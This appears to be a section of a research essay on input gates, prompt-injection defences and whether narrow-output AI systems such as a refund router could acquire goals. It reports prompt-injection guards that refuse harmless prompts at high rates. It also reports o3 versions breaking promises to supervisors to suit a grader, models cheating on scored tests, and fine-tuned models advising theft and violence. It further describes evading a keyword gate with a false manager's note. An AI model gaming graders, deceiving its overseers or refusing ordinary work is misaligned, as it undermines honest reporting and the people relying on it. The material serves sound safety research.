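Goldwasser and colleagues had already obtained guarantees against arbitrary inputs by giving the gate more information. Their gate sees a whole batch of incoming inputs, without the right answers, before it decides which to refuse. They assume nothing about those inputs, but they do assume that the right answer depends only on the input and follows the same rule in training and in use. The rule must also belong to a known set of classifiers with finite VC dimension *d*. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

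1. Fit a classifier to the labelled training examples.
2. Search the set for a rival that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the incoming inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree, then search again among the remaining inputs.
4. Stop when no such rival is left.

The true rule is in the set and fits the training examples. If the first classifier were wrong about many of the inputs it still admits, the true rule would count as a rival and the search would have continued. The classifier must therefore make few errors on the admitted inputs, even though the algorithm has no correct answers for the batch.

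With *n* training examples and *n* incoming inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues define

*ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*) / *n*

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gate refuses at most a fraction *ε* of inputs from the training source, and the system answers at most a fraction 2*ε* of inputs from the new source wrongly. For example, *d* is 10 for a rule that divides inputs described by nine numbers with one flat boundary. With a million training examples and *δ* = 0.01, *ε* is about 3.4%. So, with probability at least 99%, the gate refuses at most about 3.4% of inputs from the training source, and the system gets at most about 6.8% of inputs from the new source wrong.

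Actual rates could be much lower than these worst-case limits. The limits are still weak for such a simple rule, and a set of classifiers rich enough to judge email would have a far higher VC dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on √(*d*/*n*) in general. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as many examples, whereas in ordinary learning it takes about twice as many.

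Refusals of the new inputs have no such limit, since a batch may consist entirely of inputs the gate should refuse. If an opponent wrote 30% of the messages, the gate in the example might refuse up to 33.4% of inputs from the mixed source, but still at most 3.4% of honest messages.

The gate must see the whole batch because an opponent who finds one error can repeat it. If the admissible inputs were fixed in advance, the gate would admit the thousandth copy as readily as the first. A gate that examines the batch can detect a suspicious cluster of messages that each look normal alone. This suits a shop that reviews its refunds every evening better than one that pays them immediately.

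The assumption about right answers is harder for the shop to meet. Two customers can send the same words about an empty parcel, one truthfully and one not, so no rule based on the text can be right both times. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best rule is wrong on a share *η* of inputs in training and in use, the combined rate of errors and refusals cannot in general be kept below a constant times √*η*. If *η* is 1%, √*η* is 10%.

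### Refusing a whole batch

Rejectron's search can take an impractically long time even for simple rules. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) made the problem easier by letting the learner reject an entire batch of inputs. If the learner accepts a batch, its classifier must have a low error rate on inputs from the same source as that batch. The learner must also have a high probability of accepting any batch that comes from the same source as the training examples.

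One of their methods calculates the mean of each feature, each product of two features, and so on, for both the batch and the training source. It rejects the batch if any of these means differ too much between the two. Otherwise, for many kinds of rule, a curve fitted to the training data will also be accurate on the batch.

This method assumes nothing about the batch, but it requires the training inputs to follow a known distribution, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian. Certifying a batch can also take far longer than ordinary learning. For yes-or-no rules on *m* features in which switching on a feature can never turn a "yes" into a "no", known learning algorithms take time that grows roughly as 2<sup>√*m*</sup>. A learner that must also certify its batches needs time that grows as 2<sup>*m*</sup>. With 100 features, and ignoring constants, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and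 learning with certification takes about 10<sup>30</sup>.

When the learner rejects a batch, it rejects honest customers' messages along with the rest. The basic definition requires it to accept a batch if the two sources are identical but lets it reject otherwise, so it may reject a whole day's complaints because the Christmas rush has changed the mix. Someone might also be able to stop the shop's refunds just by sending enough odd messages.

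*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gave the first provably efficient algorithms with such guarantees for neural networks, again with conditions on the training data. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed why such conditions are hard to avoid. Without them, an efficient method for rejecting whole batches can be converted into an efficient method for refusing single inputs. Researchers already had strong evidence that refusing single inputs is intractable even when the rule to be learned is a single flat boundary, and that evidence now applies to rejecting batches too. For a flat boundary, the learner can avoid this difficulty if, before seeing the batch, it can ask for the right answers to inputs it chooses. This gives some theoretical support for paying people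 to label well-chosen test cases.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found much faster ways to refuse single inputs when the training distribution is well behaved. They also guarantee a limit on errors, which falls as the gate is allowed to refuse more ordinary inputs. Suppose one rule is wrong about 0.1% of the training examples and 0.1% of the new inputs, and no available rule does better on either. If the gate may refuse a share *η* of ordinary inputs, the limit is 0.1% + 0.2%/*η*, plus a small term that shrinks with more data.

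| Ordinary inputs the gate may refuse | Guaranteed limit on errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1% |
| 5% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 1.1% |

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026), the most recent advance, tightens the guarantee for batches when no rule is perfect. If the best rule errs on 1% of inputs in both training and use, the earlier guarantee allowed about 3% errors, and the new one allows about 2%. Both limits depend on how well a single rule can fit the old and new answers together, which nobody can generally estimate without some of the new answers. If the shop stopped giving refunds for dented boxes, for instance, customers' messages might look the same as before, so the gate would not detect the change, although many of the old labels would now be wrong.

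Nobody has shown that emails or complaints satisfy the conditions in these theorems, so the theorems are more useful for identifying what a gate needs, such as access to recent messages and fresh labels, than for predicting how well a particular gate will work.

### Harmless prompts that defences refuse

The gates that firms use against prompt injection are mostly classifiers trained on examples of attacks, and they have no such guarantees. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether these defences recognise attacks or just features that attacks tend to have. They gave harmless prompts to five separate guards and to models fine-tuned to resist injection.

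In one experiment, each prompt contained two unrelated, harmless questions from a standard test covering 57 subjects. The experiment used models fine-tuned with SecAlign or StruQ, a related method that trains a model to follow only the instructions in a marked part of the prompt.

| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no added defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
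| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no added defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Injections in the training data often came late in the prompt, and the models seem to have learned to treat whatever comes late as suspect. Many injections also look like an unrelated second request, so the models were partly doing what their developers had trained them to do. But a customer's message that asks about a refund and then about opening hours would look much the same.

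The guards had a different weakness. Li and colleagues measured how often each guard refused ordinary harmless prompts and how often it refused 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". They also removed those words from the 113 prompts and retested the guards. Comparing the two versions is cleaner because the rest of each prompt stayed the same.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts refused | Prompts with trigger words refused | Same prompts without those words refused |
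|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words reduced ProtectAIv2's refusals by 30 percentage points, so it relied on them. The words explain few of Deepset's refusals, because it refused nearly everything in this set with or without them. LakeraGuard still refused almost half of the prompts without the words, compared with 9% of ordinary prompts, so something else about these prompts must have caused refusals. Trigger words had a much smaller effect on the fine-tuned models, which refused at most 16% of the prompts that contained them.

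Even the lowest of these rates would be expensive for a shop. Suppose it receives 10,000 honest messages and 10 hostile ones a day, and its gate refuses 7.4% of the honest ones. If the gate also caught all ten attacks, clerks would have to read 750 messages a day, one in 75 of them hostile. Reading them at €2 each would cost €1,500 a day, while ten wrong refunds would cost €400. The gate could still be well worth having if a single successful attack exposed a password.

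A real gate would also miss some attacks. If it checks for words such as "override", an attacker could easily avoid it by writing a false note about a manager's decision instead of a command.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Better training data, such as more harmless prompts that resemble attacks, might correct some of these faults. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no quick filter can work, however developers train it. They consider a firm that does not trust its model and wants a filter to reject prompts that would make the model produce something harmful, while admitting nearly all innocent prompts. The firm may query the model while training the filter, but the filter runs without full access to the model's design and weights.

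The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These can be set quickly but take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts take about as long to produce as the innocent ones. If the model is set up to work with the attacker, for instance through a shared secret key, even much slower filters fail.

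Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's output. Such a filter can fail even when it has more computing time than the model. This matters for summaries and other long texts. A router with four labels hardly needs such a filter, because the shop can specify in advance what each label will trigger.

One paper concludes that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. A filter able to catch every harmful prompt would have to be about as powerful as the model. A firm could then use the filter in place of the model, but it would need some reason to trust the filter. The need for such a powerful filter fits the view that a task is only as narrow as its inputs.

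The theorem is narrower than that conclusion because it proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason to be careful with a model from an untrusted supplier, but much weaker evidence that a gate that uses little compute cannot keep poems and job applications away from a refund router. The theorem also leaves open how well developers can do by working inside the model, as with ASIDE and the attention gates.

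It also doesn't affect gates that only check a grammar. A short program can determine whether a chess position is legal, however long the chess program behind it takes to choose a move. Ball and colleagues' filter has to predict whether a prompt will lead to harm, which is much harder than checking whether it follows a rule. A legality check would not make a treacherous chess program safe, because someone could still use a legal position as a secret signal to it. But as long as ordinary code accepts only legal moves from the program, the signal could change only the program's next move.

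## Whether learning from open input gives a narrow-output system goals

Suppose the shop's refund router understands complaints as well as its clerks do. It might still issue wrong refunds because dishonest customers steer it, or because training has given it an aim of its own, so that it chooses labels for what they lead to. Steering would send refunds to customers whose wording influenced the router, whereas an aim would make it lean towards the same result whoever wrote the message, even when the customer was honest and asked for nothing unusual.

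Drexler held that broad knowledge need not make a system strategic. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that training could make a system strategic anyway.

### How training could produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so, so it isn't an optimizer. They say image classifiers in general aren't optimizers either, because training makes them accurate without making them search for anything.

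They first claim that performing well takes a minimum amount of selection, measured by how many times the space of possible behaviours is halved. Training can do this selection in advance and store suitable responses, or it can produce a system that does the selection itself when it meets a new case.

Variety favours the second arrangement. Suppose a system faces *N* kinds of situation, each needing completely different behaviour, and training can do *P* bits of selection in total. If the system does *x* bits of its own in each situation, and giving it that ability costs training *f*(*x*) bits, the selection behind each response is

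(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Training must divide its remaining effort among all *N* situations, while the system can apply its own *x* bits to whichever one it is in. For example, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*<sup>2</sup>.

| Kinds of situation | Best value of *x* | Bits of stored selection per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, a system that faces ten kinds of situation relies almost entirely on stored responses, but with 200 kinds it is best to put all the training into the search. They admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

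They add two other reasons why a search might appear. First, training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be shorter to describe than the list of turns through one long maze. Training on a single maze might therefore produce a solver for all of them. Second, people often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts people may need machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could reuse for its own search.

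Training scores a system on its outputs, not on what its search looks for. If every door in the training mazes is red, a system that looks for doors and one that looks for red things get the same score. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

### Which steps need open input

The *N* in the formula is the number of situations that need different behaviour, not the number of different inputs. A spam filter may read a billion different emails, but it has only two possible responses. By Hubinger and colleagues' measure, picking one of *K* labels takes at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits of selection, so a search over outputs could contribute at most one bit for the spam filter and two for the refund router. Translating a long document takes thousands of bits, so a search would be much more useful in a translator.

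A learned filter might still search for something other than its answer, such as the most plausible explanation of an email, much as TAUM-AVIATION's parser had to find the right grammatical reading of a sentence among many. But the objective of that search would be to fit the text. If the objective were slightly wrong, the filter would misread emails, which is very different from preferring some future state of the shop.

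Search doesn't require open input. Chess and Go have narrow inputs and outputs, and they are among the clearest cases where search improves play, which is why developers build it into programs for those games by hand. Open input instead supplies knowledge of people and events. A chess program that has only seen chess positions can't have a goal about refunds, because nothing inside it represents refunds.

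| Step in the argument | What open input contributes | What long answers or long tasks contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A search beats stored responses | Something, if different inputs need different behaviour | A lot, since two labels leave little to search |
| A search is shorter to describe than its results | Little, since one maze can be enough | A lot, since the results must be long |
| Predicting people provides machinery for searching | A lot | Little |
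| The learned objective differs from the intended one | Unclear | Some, through delayed effects |
| The objective leads to plans | Knowledge of the world to plan with | Occasions when a choice now pays off later |

The fourth row is unclear because variety has opposite effects. More varied mazes would include some blue doors and so penalise a system that looks for red ones. But Hubinger and colleagues also expect complex environments to offer more substitutes for the intended objective, and to make pursuing a convenient substitute more worthwhile than working out the intended objective each time.

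They suggest restricting the tasks on which developers train systems, for example by building many separate services, as Drexler proposed. On the reading above, a spam filter is restricted in the way that matters most for search, but not in the way that matters for modelling people.

### The case for short episodes

Drexler's point about translators also applies to the router. If developers score it on one label at a time, planning for next week's complaints does not raise its score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the general principle the behavioral selection model, in which training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. Training would therefore select a habit of planning ahead only if the habit improved the current label.

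*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* similarly claims that reinforcement learning on tasks that take a long series of actions creates pressure to seek power as a means to other things. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers might remove such tendencies. A router trained on clerks' labels gets only supervised fine-tuning.

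This is a strong case, but it has a gap. Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards, if the trait tends to accompany answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off from the prompt and the answer, one step of training changes its average level *T* by

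Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint in the question, and one step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance of *s* and *ω* is 0.05, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%.

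Soubki and colleagues' main experiment comes close to a narrow output. They trained a small, half-billion-parameter language model to answer arithmetic questions with one option letter, and rewarded only correct letters. Most versions of the training added a remark that somebody had suggested a particular answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the version. They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, were hardly affected.

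Following a hint that is right half the time is a sensible policy for a model that is bad at arithmetic, so the reward did favour it indirectly. Training thus let whoever writes the hint choose the model's answer letter, and the model shows no preference of its own among the letters. The same process might help explain why a false note about an editor's decision can control the output of a news classifier, if such notes were usually true in training.

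### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

A model might also learn to aim at the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores it) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that does what they want.

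To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite preferences. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Training on the documents changed what the model believed without adding anything to its prompt that it might have recognised as a test. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

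They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely in trivial matters such as quotation marks. When the documents set two parties other than a grader against each other, the models' leaning changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that the training made these versions of o3 more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient to whatever they had read. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 points towards the grader,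 compared with 33 for the original.

The versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Current commercial models also seem to cheat much less than their predecessors. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the firm Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time. A low rate of cheating is welcome, but a reward-seeking model would also stop cheating if it believed its grader would notice.

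All of these models write text or code, often over many steps. For a classifier, reward-seeking is hard to distinguish from doing the task, because the task is to predict the label the grader will accept. The two would differ only where the grader's labels are wrong. If clerks habitually reject complaints written in poor English, a router trained to predict their decisions will learn to do the same, and it doesn't need a goal to do so. Højmark and colleagues mention a real pneumonia classifier that was right for the wrong reason, because it had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. The classifier relied on a bad proxy, but there is no sign that it was trying to achieve anything.

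### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

Højmark's team varied the amount of training, so their results don't show the effect of variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework could help test the so far mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

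One hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show why this might happen. In each environment, an AI can either reason about how its work will be scored or rely on skills specific to that environment. It improves faster at whichever approach it uses more. If reasoning about the grader gives some advantage on average, and what the AI learns about graders transfers to other environments at least as well as the specific skills do, then adding environments favours reward-seeking. With enough environments, reward-seeking becomes the main approach even if the AI rarely reasoned that way at the start.

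Both conditions may fail. One reader pointed out that thinking about the grader might be useful only to a model that already has the specific skill, in which case training would do little to favour a model with both. Variety also favours general methods of every kind, and most of them are harmless. Arithmetic, for example, transfers across many environments and has nothing to do with graders. The post tested none of this on a real model.

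In this argument, an environment is a task with its own way of scoring, so a spam filter that reads a billion emails still has only one. Open input therefore adds very little variety. A typed decision model can have a great deal of variety, because its developers may train it on hundreds of kinds of question, as Fastino Labs did with GLiDE. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, the narrow-output systems of most concern are the general-purpose ones, especially where developers use reinforcement learning and let the model reason before it answers. A model that returns its label in one step writes no reasoning that training could reinforce, although Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

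### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it behaved worse in general, a result they called emergent misalignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Fine-tuning a model on nineteenth-century bird names similarly led it to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

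Whether training on bad behaviour makes a model worse elsewhere seems to depend on the reason for the behaviour. A model could learn to write the insecure code without becoming worse elsewhere if the code was for a class on computer security. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a version of Claude that they had trained in the worst environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks, but on tests unrelated to hacking or grading it was no worse than the ordinary model. It helped with requests it would otherwise refuse, but only if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

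So whether that model misbehaved depended on what its input looked like. If a typed decision model had a similar tendency, an outsider might be able to trigger it by making a complaint resemble a test. The distinction between a system with its own aims and one that outsiders can steer would then be less sharp, because the outsider would be steering the system by triggering one of its own aims.

Good behaviour learned in one area can carry over to others too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that adding a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness improved a model on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and cheating.

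Astral Codex Ten also describes a theory by the blogger Nostalgebraist that training spreads a model's reflexes to new settings but not its goal-seeking. A reflex is something a model does without working through it first, like writing in a clickbait style, while goal-seeking develops over many steps. A label produced in a single step would be a reflex under this theory. Bad training could, for example, make the router tend to reject complaints, and that tendency could spread to new products, but it would not be a plan. The theory supports the case for short episodes, though the evidence for it is mainly Nostalgebraist's everyday experience with two models.

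None of these experiments tested a classifier or a typed decision model, so their bearing on systems with narrow outputs is indirect.

### Trained from scratch or cut down

How indirect the evidence is depends on where the system came from. A filter trained from scratch on labelled emails has learned only what helped it label them. It has no preference among historical figures, for example, that further training could change. A filter built on a general language model starts with knowledge of how all sorts of people talk and behave, including schemers, and restricting its output to two labels does not remove that knowledge.

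The outcome of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's starting point. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, and *Physics of RL* both describe rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the approach a model uses more improves faster. A general model that sometimes reasons about graders already has a tendency that training can strengthen, while a model trained from scratch on emails would first have to develop it.

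The Jatmo models, which had learned to continue text of every kind but not to follow instructions, fall somewhere in between. A system trained from scratch on open input may soon become similar to them. A developer who wants a filter to understand every email has to train it on an enormous range of text, and the more the filter learns about people from that text, the more it resembles a general model with a small output.

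### How to separate steering from aims

Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to the refund router. They would start with a router built on a general language model and train two copies further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set would describe auditors who score the router higher when it labels doubtful complaints "refund", and the other would describe auditors who prefer "reject". Both copies would then label the same doubtful complaints, none of which mention auditors or ask for a particular label.

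No outsider could cause a difference between the copies, because they receive identical messages. But a router might simply adopt any preference it has read about, so the researchers would need another pair of copies whose documents attribute the same preferences to customers. Only a clearly larger shift towards the auditors' preferences than towards the customers' would suggest reward-seeking. With about 1,600 complaints per copy, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points. They could also reverse the labels' consequences while keeping the names. If the router were merely biased towards the word "refund", it would still favour that label after the reversal.

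To test whether open input or task length produces planning, researchers could train small routers from scratch in four ways. Half the routers would read complaints in a restricted sublanguage, and half would read open text. Within each half, some would get a separate score for each label, and others would get one score for twenty messages in a row. In every version, sending a message to a clerk would make the next few messages easier, so a router that planned ahead would send too many messages to the clerk early on.

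If open input is enough to produce planning, the routers that read open text would do this even when each label was scored separately. If planning depends on the length of the task, only the routers scored on twenty messages at a time would do it, whatever they read. Repeating the experiment with routers cut down from a general model would show whether planning carries over from that model. The researchers would have to compare routers of about equal accuracy, because a router that has trouble classifying open text might ask a clerk for that reason alone.
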